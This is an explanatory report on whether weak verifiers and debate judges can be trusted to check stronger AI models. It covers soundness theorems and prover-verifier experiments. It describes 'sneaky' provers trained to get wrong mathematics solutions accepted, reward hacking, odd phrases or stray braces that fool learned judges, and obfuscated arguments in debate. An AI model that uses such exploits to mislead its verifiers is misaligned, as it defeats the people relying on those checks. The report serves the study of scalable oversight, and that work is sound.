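# Does Resisting a Trained Adversary Show That a Verifier Cannot Be Fooled?

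## What it means for a verifier to be sound

A verifier is a person or model that accepts or rejects answers from a more capable system, the prover. The prover gives an answer, usually with an argument for it, and may be dishonest. A verifier is sound if no prover can make it accept a wrong answer. The idea comes from computational complexity theory in the 1980s. AI researchers adopted it because they expect models to become more capable than the people who supervise them, and they want those people, or smaller models they already trust, to still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Several groups now train models in games with a prover and a verifier. Some report that the verifier has become hard to fool, often on the evidence that an adversary trained in the same game failed to fool it.

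In the example used throughout this report, a large language model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems and writes out its working. A small language model, the verifier, reads the problem and the working and scores how likely the final answer is to be right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI built this setup in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). According to OpenAI's announcement, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the large model had about a thousand times the training compute of the small one. The announcement includes this problem: Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father's correct age is 45. A prover trained to mislead wrote a tidy solution that correctly gives Shawna's age as 9, but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. In a later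 round, it made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A verifier that accepts either solution has been fooled, and the solution it accepts is called an exploit.

The verifier is deliberately weaker than the prover. If people had a trusted system as strong as the prover, they could ask it their questions directly and skip the checking. The arrangement therefore depends on checking being easier than solving, which it often is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go better than any person. No human can tell it which move to make, but it is easy to work out who has won at the end.

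### Completeness and soundness

Complexity theorists pin the idea down with two conditions. Let L be the set of true claims; in the example, "the answer to this problem is 45" is a claim, and it belongs to L. A prover P exchanges messages with a verifier V, who then accepts or rejects the claim x. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, give the conditions in their textbook form:

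- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every x in L, Pr[V accepts x] ≥ 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every prover P and every x not in L, Pr[V accepts x] ≤ ε_s.

The two error levels, ε_c and ε_s, are constants no larger than 1/3. The verifier has limited computing time, while the prover has no limit. In the simplest case, the proof is a single message, such as a written solution that the verifier reads once.

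Completeness requires only one honest prover whose correct answers the verifier accepts. Soundness is a claim about every prover, including those that nobody has trained or would know how to train, and most of the difficulty comes from this difference. A single prover that gets a false claim accepted more often than ε_s shows that the verifier is unsound, but even a hundred provers that fail to do so would not establish that it is sound.

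For some problems, a short argument can establish a claim about every possible prover. Suppose a prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles the names of its dots, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about the coin toss, so any prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right in all of 23 rounds is 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. This bound applies even to provers that do not exist yet, as long as the coin toss stays hidden. Shu and colleagues hold the protocols in their benchmark to the same bound.

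A person can use the same method on a smaller scale. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who has to decide whether a language model is right that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defence.

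Users of a neural network that has learned to grade mathematics have nothing comparable to reason from. *Trust but Verify* (2026), an experiment in which language models play both roles, claims no formal guarantees because a language-model verifier near the limit of its competence may reject good arguments or miss the flaw in bad ones.

Papers on trained verifiers define soundness as a condition on every case, but they differ on which cases count. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, introduced the prover-verifier game and start from the textbook definition, that no prover can trick a sound verifier. Kirchner and colleagues count only provers of the same model class as the honest one, since they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating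 Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define soundness over solutions instead of provers, and require the verifier to give a score of zero to every possible wrong solution to every problem. If a verifier gives a nonzero score to a wrong solution that no model in the class would ever write, it is unsound by Kim and Lee's definition but can still be sound by Kirchner and colleagues'. Even this narrower definition covers far more provers than any laboratory will train.

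The same two papers define completeness differently. Kirchner and colleagues require that the helpful prover solve every problem correctly and that the verifier accept all of its solutions. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions, so a prover can be checkable and still sometimes wrong. Kim and Lee's definition is more useful here because it separates how well the verifier checks solutions from how well the prover solves problems.

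In debate, the other game relevant here, two provers, called debaters, argue in front of the verifier, called the judge. A critic is a debater who argues against the answer the other debater proposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define completeness and soundness for debate using two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If the claim is true, the honest debater defending it must win with probability at least c against every possible opponent. If the claim is false, every possible defender must win with probability at most s against the honest critic. Soundness in a debate is therefore a property of the judge together with a critic who plays well, and the definition gives no guarantee about the same judge without that critic.

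Experimenters can report only measured soundness, meaning how rarely the verifier accepted wrong answers from the particular adversaries they tried. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a low rate of false acceptance on wrong solutions found with a limited amount of optimisation, and they concede that "there is no simple way to evaluate" robustness to all the misleading provers in the class. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish guarantees that hold for every strategy a prover might use from error rates averaged over a collection of tasks. A verifier can have a low average error rate and still accept one kind of wrong answer every time.

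### Training the two games

Both games use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a stand-in for the true reward and expect the two to rise together, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains.

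Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If the reward is a verifier's approval, every exploit of the verifier is an opportunity for reward hacking.

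The prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues ran goes in rounds. They split the training problems in half so that the prover and verifier never learn from the same problem. At the start of each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of both, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier by reinforcement learning, with a prompt assigning it one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct and convincing solutions, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect and convincing ones. The incorrect solutions it finds join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once should stop working. Both models return to their starting weights each round, and only the data carries over. Every step needs an answer key to identify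 the incorrect solutions. According to OpenAI, training ends when the sneaky prover can no longer convince the verifier of anything incorrect.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the models improve by playing against each other. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a current version at Google DeepMind. One debater writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic argues that it is wrong, and a smaller model acts as the judge, voting eight times on who has won. If six of the eight votes go to the solution, its writer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A single network plays both debaters under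 different prompts. The judge stays fixed throughout training, and the experimenters use the answer key only afterwards, to check how often the judge was right.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A verifier is sound if no adversary can get it to accept an incorrect solution. Suppose the sneaky prover can no longer get any incorrect solutions accepted by the small verifier. How much evidence is this that the verifier is sound, given that it comes from one adversary trained with one reward for a limited time?

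On its own, an adversary's failure to fool a verifier may be very weak evidence that the verifier is sound. If the small verifier accepts any solution containing some odd phrase, but the sneaky prover never happens to write it, the experiment's false acceptance rate is zero, even though a prover that did write the phrase would fool the verifier on every problem. Real judges have such flaws, and some accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) points out that a judge can have a flaw like this without the model trained against it ever exploiting it. How much a failed attack shows depends on how hard and how widely the adversary searched, and on what else was changing during the search.

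In the prover-verifier game, the verifier learns from the adversary's attacks. If the adversary then fails, the verifier may have learned to check the arithmetic or only to recognize how this adversary writes. Anil and colleagues warn that high accuracy during training can come from the verifier spotting the prover's "tell", a surface feature that happens to accompany wrong answers. A verifier that had learned to distrust a certain phrase would reject the solution that makes the father 36 because of its wording, and would accept the same solution from a prover with a different style. The last round is already a modest test of the final verifier, because in each round the prover trains against a verifier that no longer changes. But the attack comes from the same starting model, trained with the same kind of reward, as the attacks the verifier has just trained on.

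Debate of the kind Kenton and colleagues ran differs in that the judge does not learn. It keeps any flaw it started with, and only the debaters change. If wrong solutions stop winning, that may be partly because a critic points out the mistakes, and the result then applies to the judge paired with that critic. The critic is also rewarded for getting the judge to reject a solution, even a correct one. If it gets a correct solution rejected, it has fooled the judge too, but this harms completeness rather than soundness.

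The closest thing to a test of soundness is to freeze the verifier and then launch a new attack on it, so that only the adversary can adapt. Anil and colleagues proposed doing this with far more resources than the prover had in training. They froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or optimised its messages directly, though both attacks started from the existing prover. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against their verifiers, using three different rewards. Such attacks can still miss flaws, since, as Anil and colleagues note, there may be false proofs that the verifier would accept but that are hard to find.

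In school mathematics an undetected exploit does little harm, because checking against the answer key eventually reveals it. These methods are meant for tasks that have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, records of what a coding agent has done, and open-ended research. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention drafting laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If correct labels existed for such work, developers would train on them directly and would not need the judge. Without labels, nobody can distinguish the wrong answers that the verifier accepts from the right ones, or count them, so trust in the verifier has to come from tests done elsewhere. Asking people to double-check may not solve this. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants researched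 a system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

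## What the soundness theorems guarantee and what they assume

On tasks with no answer key, a proof of soundness would be worth more than any number of failed attacks. Several papers on these games do prove theorems about soundness, but the theorems differ in which provers they cover and on which problems. Roughly from strongest to weakest, someone might claim that:

1. No prover of any kind can make the verifier accept a wrong answer to any problem, except with a small stated probability.
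2. No prover in a stated class can do so, for example no model of a given size and architecture.
3. The prover that earns the most reward against this verifier does not do so.
4. Provers rarely succeed on average over some collection of problems, though they may succeed every time on a few of them.
5. The prover from one training run did not succeed.

The order is only rough, because averaging over problems can weaken any of the other claims. An experiment with a co-trained adversary directly supports only the last claim. Inferring the third claim requires that training found the prover's best reply, and inferring the first two requires further assumptions.

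### Equilibria and the order of play

Anil and colleagues worked out the outcome of a prover-verifier game when both players play as well as they can. In their version, every question has a yes-or-no answer. The prover always argues for yes, and the verifier assigns a probability v to yes. The prover's loss is −log v. The verifier's loss is −log v when the true answer is yes and −log(1 − v) when it is no. Each player minimizes its own loss, so they cooperate on questions whose answer is yes and compete on the rest.

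A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can lower its own loss by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will give its best reply. A verifier in a Nash equilibrium only has to do well against the prover it currently faces, while a verifier that leads has to do well against the prover's best reply to it, which is much closer to soundness.

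It also matters whether the players commit to a strategy before or after seeing the problem. A player who commits before needs a general rule, while one who commits after can tailor its strategy to that problem. Combining the two choices gives eight games. For each, Anil and colleagues asked whether an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound verifier, and whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium.

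| Order of events | Equilibrium guarantees soundness and completeness | Sound and complete protocols are equilibria | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Prover and verifier together, problem | No | Yes | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
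| Problem, prover and verifier together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier sees the problem before choosing its rule. It can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and reach a perfect loss without reading the prover's message.

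"Flood-the-zone" is named after the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that nobody can tell what is true. Suppose half the answers are yes and the prover has to commit to a strategy first. If its messages reveal the correct answer, the verifier learns to assign probability zero to yes whenever the answer is no, and the prover's loss is infinite. If it sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than assign probability one half to yes, and the prover's loss is −log₂(1/2), or one bit. The prover therefore minimizes its loss by sending messages that carry no information.

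The coordination problem arises when the players choose at the same time. A verifier that ignores every message and a prover that writes worthless proofs are in a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by changing its strategy alone. A trained adversary could not influence this verifier, but the verifier would still accept wrong answers whenever its own guess was wrong.

These failures disappear when the verifier moves first. If the verifier commits to a rule with an exploit, the prover's best reply uses the exploit, so the verifier's loss is above zero. By assumption, a complete and sound rule is also available. If the verifier had committed to that rule, the prover would have answered with correct proofs and the verifier's loss would have been zero, so a rule with an exploit cannot be part of an equilibrium. Conversely, a complete and sound verifier has zero loss and the prover cannot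 fool it, so neither has a reason to change strategy.

The argument is short and relies on several assumptions. The verifier must be able to represent a complete and sound rule, which nobody can promise for a small neural network grading mathematics. The prover must give the best possible reply, not just the one it reached in training. The guarantee that no prover can fool the verifier covers only provers in the set the theorist defined. The theorem also applies only to exact equilibria. Anil and colleagues leave approximate ones to future work and warn that deploying a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

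In their experiments they looked for Nash equilibria, because it takes a lot of computation to work out how the prover's best reply shifts with each change to the verifier. They justify this by noting that every Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier is also a Nash equilibrium, so one can find a Nash equilibrium and then check whether it is also a Stackelberg equilibrium of this kind. The check is to freeze the verifier and attack it. Training the prover further corresponds to the order in which the problem comes last, and optimising individual messages corresponds to the order in which the prover sees the problem first. The theorem does not replace this attack, because unless the frozen verifier withstands it, nothing shows that the theorem applies to the trained network.

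Ordinary gradient descent, with both players learning at once, provably reaches the right protocol on one toy task. The prover sees a single bit and tries to convince the verifier that it is 1, but the rules forbid the prover from sending the message "1" when the bit is 0. Since the prover cannot forge that message, the game contains no exploit that training could fail to find.

### From every mapping to one family of models

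Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their game with a helpful and a sneaky role. They assume that the prover gets a higher reward for any solution that fits its role than for any that does not, and that among solutions that fit, the reward is higher for more convincing ones. They also assume that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under these assumptions, the verifier is complete and sound exactly when it is part of a Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads.

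The proof depends on that proviso. If the verifier gives a positive score to a wrong solution of one problem, the sneaky prover could earn more reward by changing only its answer to that problem. It was therefore not playing its best reply, so the game was not at equilibrium. The altered prover is always among the set of all mappings, but it may not be among language models of a certain kind, since all of a network's answers come from the same weights. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and cover only a subset of the mappings, and that nothing guarantees that training will find the equilibrium efficiently. The theorem also covers only problems that have some chance of coming up in the game.

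The working definition of soundness covers only the helpful prover's model family. Three possible solutions to a problem about Shawna's father illustrate what the definition leaves out.

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier's score | Can a model in the family write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 45 | 1 | Yes |
| Multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36 | 36 | 0 | Yes |
| An odd phrase, then 36 | 36 | 1 | No |

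The helpful prover writes the correct working. The sneaky prover can only write the slip, which the verifier rejects. The verifier's loss is zero, no player can do better, and the verifier is sound by the family definition, but it will still accept 36 every time someone types the odd phrase.

The flaw is harmless if only models from the family ever submit solutions to the verifier. But a larger successor might fall outside the family, and so might a person or the same model after further training with another method.

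The theorem can also fail for provers within the restricted class. Suppose there are two equally likely problems and the class contains only two sneaky provers. The first gives wrong solutions to both problems, and the verifier rejects both. The second gives a wrong solution to problem one, which the verifier accepts, but solves problem two correctly, which a sneaky prover is not supposed to do. Let the reward for a wrong solution be the verifier's score and the reward for a correct one be −2, the penalty Kirchner and colleagues use in one of their rewards. The first prover averages 0, and the second averages (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. The first is therefore the best reply, and the verifier is at equilibrium with zero loss even though the second prover can fool it. Even a perfectly trained adversary would not reveal the exploit, because the second prover loses more reward on problem two than it gains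 on problem one.

### Random errors, more rounds and more provers

Both theorems describe a verifier that makes no errors, but real verifiers make some, and the classical theory allows a small error probability. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that the equivalence found by Anil and colleagues fails once the verifier may randomize its answers and err with some probability. A verifier-led equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system, because the loss is averaged over problems. If one true claim comes up far more often than the others, the rule that minimizes the average loss may be one that gets that claim right but also accepts false claims.

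They fix this by scoring both players on worst-case error rates. The verifier's loss becomes its highest error rate on any true claim plus its highest error rate on any false claim. The prover's loss is the first rate minus the second. They also let the players exchange messages over several rounds, which greatly widens the range of problems a limited verifier can in principle check. In this game, a pair of strategies is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier.

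"Valid" here requires only that the two error rates add up to less than 1, so a verifier that accepts every true claim, and each false claim with probability 0.9, would qualify. Requiring 44 passes in a row, with fresh randomness each time, cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to less than 1%. But repetition works only if the verifier's errors are random. If the same odd phrase fools a network into accepting a false claim every time, the network's error rate on that claim is 1, and repetition does not lower it.

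The theorem extends to two provers whom the verifier can cross-examine separately. The provers may agree on a joint plan and share random numbers beforehand, but they must not communicate during questioning. Soundness must hold against every such pair. The corresponding equilibrium concept is correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a signal they both see. The provers could be two copies of one model, since the theorem allows any amount of prior agreement, but the guarantee would not hold if there were a hidden channel between them.

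Worst-case losses are hard to train on because no dataset contains every problem. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average loss on enough examples also keeps the worst case low, but they note that these conditions do not always hold. One can instead add an adversary that picks the problems, but it would need to be able to produce any problem. Their experiments used neither such an adversary nor the more advanced methods they describe for finding Stackelberg equilibria, and they write that the work should not "be understood as guaranteeing safety".

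### Debate when nobody can find the flaw

The original theory of debate, from Irving and colleagues, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When one debater defends a false claim by splitting it into sub-claims, its opponent can then work out which sub-claim is false and point the judge to it, but real models cannot always do this.

In the simplest recursive debate, the defender splits a question into sub-questions y₁, …, y_q and answers each one. The critic disputes one answer, and the debate continues on that sub-question. The defender can choose the split so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater can feasibly tell which. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates with prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that a huge composite number is prime. It divides the possible factors into a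 thousand ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic can run a fast test that shows the number is composite, so it knows that the claim about at least one range is false. To show which one, it would have to find a factor, which can be infeasible for numbers this large. If it picks a range at random, it will probably lose, even though the defender's original claim is false.

A critic could lose in this way even if the judge had no flaws. A critic's failure to refute an argument is therefore weak evidence for the argument, however well the critic was trained.

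In prover-estimator debate, the critic gives each sub-claim a probability instead of having to name the false one. If one sub-claim in a thousand is false and no feasible computation can tell which, a condition called computational indistinguishability, giving each a probability of 0.999 is about as good as anyone can do. The method works only if the decomposition is stable, meaning that such small doubts about the parts cannot overturn the whole. The defender's claim about the prime number fails that condition because a single factor anywhere refutes it.

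*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further limits of the guarantee. First, it holds on average over a distribution of questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, it is a Stackelberg guarantee, meaning that for each dishonest defender there is a critic that beats it, but the winning critic may depend on the defender in complicated ways. Training therefore has to produce the right critic for each defender, and a critic that beat the defender it trained with may lose to a new defender.

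Li and colleagues' own protocol removes both limits for the same class of problems. Their example is a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the defender says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be false, since otherwise 50 or more papers would still support it. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one in four chance of hitting a false statement, without knowing which ones are false. Now suppose the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim. One false statement would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol forbids arguments this sensitive to small errors. If the critic shows that the defender's argument is one of them, the defender loses immediately.

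The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each sub-claim i gets a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, so that any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. Using weights that reach this minimum, the critic picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, reversing the defender's false answers would change it, so their weights add up to at least 1 and the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The value of ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and n for an argument in which all n steps have to be right.

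The debate then continues on the chosen sub-claim, and after d levels a human judges the small remaining question. A false answer at the top loses with probability at least ρ^−d, whatever the defender does and whatever the question is. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is one chance in 1,024 per run, so catching a false answer with 99% probability could take about 4,700 runs, each ending in a human judgement. Checking the whole tree, with 99 sub-claims under each claim, would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask the human judge questions needs at least ρ^d of them, up to a constant factor.

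This guarantee depends little on the critic's training, because the critic follows a fixed procedure for computing the weights and sampling, and that procedure works against every defender. Training still has to produce an honest defender who can find stable decompositions and answer every sub-question in them. Otherwise, true claims lose as well, and the protocol is sound but of little use.

The theorem requires much more of the judge. Zhang and colleagues observe that this kind of analysis treats human judgements as defining what is correct. If people reliably get some small question wrong, a dishonest defender can rest its argument on that question. The critic correctly selects the false sub-claim, but the judge confirms it and the defender wins. The theorem still holds, because its definitions count the judge's answer as correct. This kind of debate protocol reduces a hard judgement to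 easy ones, but it does not remove exploits in the easy ones.

### What debaters can learn from an unreliable judge

These theorems also do not cover how the debaters are trained. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. In their model, the debaters have to infer the judge's standards from its verdicts. Questions arrive one at a time. For each question, one debater, the defender, proposes an answer and the other debates it with them. Both see the verdict but never the true answer. A proposed answer counts as a mistake if it is false.

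Lechner and colleagues construct problems that debaters can learn after a constant number of mistakes if they cooperate, but cannot learn if they work against each other. This undercuts the usual assumption that debate works because the debaters oppose each other, at least during learning. They also consider a judge who gives wrong verdicts in k rounds. For any constant d above 1, there are problems where the best deterministic learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes with the faulty one. With d = 50 and 20 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. By comparison, when a learner sees the labels directly and 20 of them are corrupt, the known bound is 20 plus terms that grow more slowly.

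The result shows that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will not necessarily produce debaters who are wrong about 1% of the time. It does not predict how a typical training run will go, because the problems are built to be difficult and the judge's errors can fall wherever they do the most damage.

### Checkers whose soundness is proved

Another approach is to train only the prover. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, explains models of this kind. The verifier is a fixed algorithm with a mathematical proof of soundness, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most δ, no matter which prover it faces. The prover gives an answer and then has to convince the verifier that the answer is right.

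If the model convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε on problems drawn from some source, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, then the model's answers to problems from that source are correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. This is because a wrong answer either fails to convince the verifier, which happens at most ε of the time, or convinces it, which happens at most δ of the time. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, at least 94.9% of answers are correct. The failure rate ε is an average that depends on training and on the source of the problems, so it can rise when the problems change. The bound δ holds for each problem separately and for every prover, including one trained for years to cheat.

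A soundness proof removes most of the worry about training against the verifier. Paradise describes a method that samples the model's attempts, keeps those the verifier accepts and trains the model on them. With a learned verifier, this would reinforce any exploit the model happened to find. With a proven verifier, exploits are rare by construction, but δ bounds the chance of accepting a false claim only for a single attempt. A prover that tries a false claim 1,000 times, with fresh randomness and a 0.001 chance of acceptance each time, has a 63% chance of getting it accepted at least once. Users of such a verifier therefore have to limit retries or choose a much smaller δ.

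Verifiers of this kind need a task that someone can write down exactly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) extend the method to computations that also consult human judgement or a database, using a single prover and no opposing debater. They consider the single prover an advantage because debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. No such method can work for every computation of this kind, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work.

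Chen and colleagues therefore assume either that the human or database answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, or that the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the answers changed. Suppose a review of a long contract uses 10,000 small human judgements and its verdict would survive errors in any 1% of them. The verifier would then need on the order of 100 judgements in their most efficient protocol for robust computations. This protocol is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Other versions are sound against provers with unlimited power but require more work from the verifier.

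Even a flawless proof of soundness covers only the statement that the verifier checks. Suppose someone translates the problem about Shawna's father into formal notation and writes "five times as old as Aliya" where the problem has "as Shawna". A proof checker will then correctly accept 15 as the answer to the formal statement, which is no longer the original problem. A prover that earns reward for accepted proofs has an incentive to find such mistranslations, and a stronger one if it also writes the formal statement. Hammond and Adam-Day study learned verifiers because they assume that an exact specification is impractical or impossible for the tasks they have in mind.

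People can also make mistakes when carrying out a sound check, and Zhang and colleagues account for this. They prove that a person who accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks has at most a chosen probability of accepting a false one, whatever strategy the model uses. The proof assumes two known numbers for each round: how often the check can pass a false claim, and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. For a random check of a schedule, the first number follows from counting the requirements. A language model could do the checking only if someone could bound how often it passes a false claim from any possible prover, and one trained adversary's failure to fool it does not establish that bound.

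## What prover-verifier experiments have measured

Nobody has such a bound for a neural network that grades written arguments, so researchers estimate its soundness by attacking it. The result depends on who attacked, how long they had and what they counted as success. These details differ so much between studies that "the verifier became robust" can mean that it rejected every false claim in the test, or only that the attacker needed more training steps than in the round before.

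### Two toy tasks

Anil and colleagues tested their verifiers on two tasks small enough that a person can see what the verifier learned. The first is the one-bit task in which the prover cannot forge the message "1". The prover chooses from 16 tokens, and the verifier sees only the token it sends. In the second, FindThePlus, the prover sees a 10 × 10 image of red and blue pixels that contains a single plus sign, and is trained to convince the verifier that the plus is blue. The verifier can process only parts of the image. It can use the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, to choose where to look, or it can ignore the message.

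They did not accept accuracy during training as a measure of success, both because of the risk of a tell and because they wanted a verifier that could withstand provers more capable than the one it trained with. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains solution-writing and verification together, describes another way training accuracy can mislead. If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver may drift into submitting empty ones. The verifier easily marks these as wrong and earns a high reward without learning anything about plausible mistakes.

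Anil and colleagues therefore froze each verifier before attacking it. They either trained the prover for 500 more steps or used an optimiser to adjust the prover's message directly. The optimiser could take up to 300 steps but almost always needed fewer. For comparison, they ran both attacks on verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the correct answer.

On the first task, the verifier from the adversarial game had a precision of 1.0 against both attacks. On FindThePlus, it had 1.0 against the optimised prover and 0.99 against optimised messages. The collaboratively trained verifiers had a precision of 0.0 in all four tests. Every verifier had a recall of 1.0, so it accepted all the true claims.

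Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, so a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of 0.0. If half the claims are true, its precision is at least 0.5. Anil and colleagues also call these figures specificity, which is the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Under that definition, 0.0 is possible and means that the collaboratively trained verifiers accepted every false claim the attackers made. The 0.99 gives a false-acceptance rate of about 1% under either definition.

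The good scores should be discounted somewhat because the researchers used the attacks to choose which verifier to report. On the first task, they trained until the frozen verifier's precision and recall reached 1. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs. A new attack on that checkpoint might succeed more than 1% of the time. The experiment shows that adversarial training can produce a verifier that withstands these attacks, but not how often it will.

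The first task allows a much better test than either attack. The prover has only 16 tokens to choose from, so feeding each one to the verifier settles the question for every possible prover. No one can test every list of 32 real numbers, but Anil and colleagues plotted the patches that the FindThePlus verifier examines. When the image contains a blue plus, the prover sends its position. Otherwise, it sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find. This suggests that the verifier is checking the image rather than the prover's style, but it does not rule out the hard-to-find false proofs they warn about.

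### School mathematics with large language models

Kirchner and colleagues were the first to train large language models in this game. They used models from the GPT-4 family. They added about 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT to a standard set of school mathematics problems, then split the data between prover and verifier.

In each round, the verifier learns to give every solution a score V. For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, its loss is

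−log σ(V_correct − V_wrong), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t),

plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the loss is about 0.05. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 3.05. Apart from the small penalty, only the difference matters, so training never sets a score above which the verifier accepts. Without such a threshold there is no false-acceptance rate to report, and Kirchner and colleagues had to measure robustness in another way.

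The prover's reward also depends on how each solution's score compares with others. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the experimenters subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores no higher than average gets a reward of −1, whether or not its answer is correct. An above-average solution gets its excess score as a reward if its answer suits the role, and the negative of that amount if it doesn't. For example, a sneaky prover gets 1.5 for a wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average, and −1.5 for a correct solution with the same score.

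This reward breaks an assumption of Kirchner and colleagues' theorem, that any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any solution that doesn't. A sneaky prover loses 1 for an unconvincing wrong solution but only 0.2 for a correct one that scores 0.2 above average. They used this reward anyway because it trained better than the alternative that satisfied the assumption.

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. The verifier may have improved, or training the helpful role may have held back the sneaky one, since both roles share one network. To separate the two explanations, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers only to attack the verifier.

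| Attacker's reward | What the attacker earns | When the attack counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Relative score, as in training | Excess score for a wrong solution, as described above | 95% of its solutions are wrong, and the wrong ones score on average as high as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Gated score | The verifier's score for a wrong solution, −2 for a correct one | The same |
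| Score only ("goodharting") | The verifier's score, whether the solution is right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of its solutions are correct |

The experiments measured steps-to-exploit, the number of reinforcement learning steps an attacker takes to succeed, against verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. Attackers generally needed more steps against larger verifiers and those from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the relative-score and score-only attackers could still exploit it until round 4.

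Kirchner and colleagues write that these attacks are "far from complete". They say a fuller test would include a range of known attacks on language models, both those that use a model's internals and those that use only its outputs.

### What 8,000 failed steps mean

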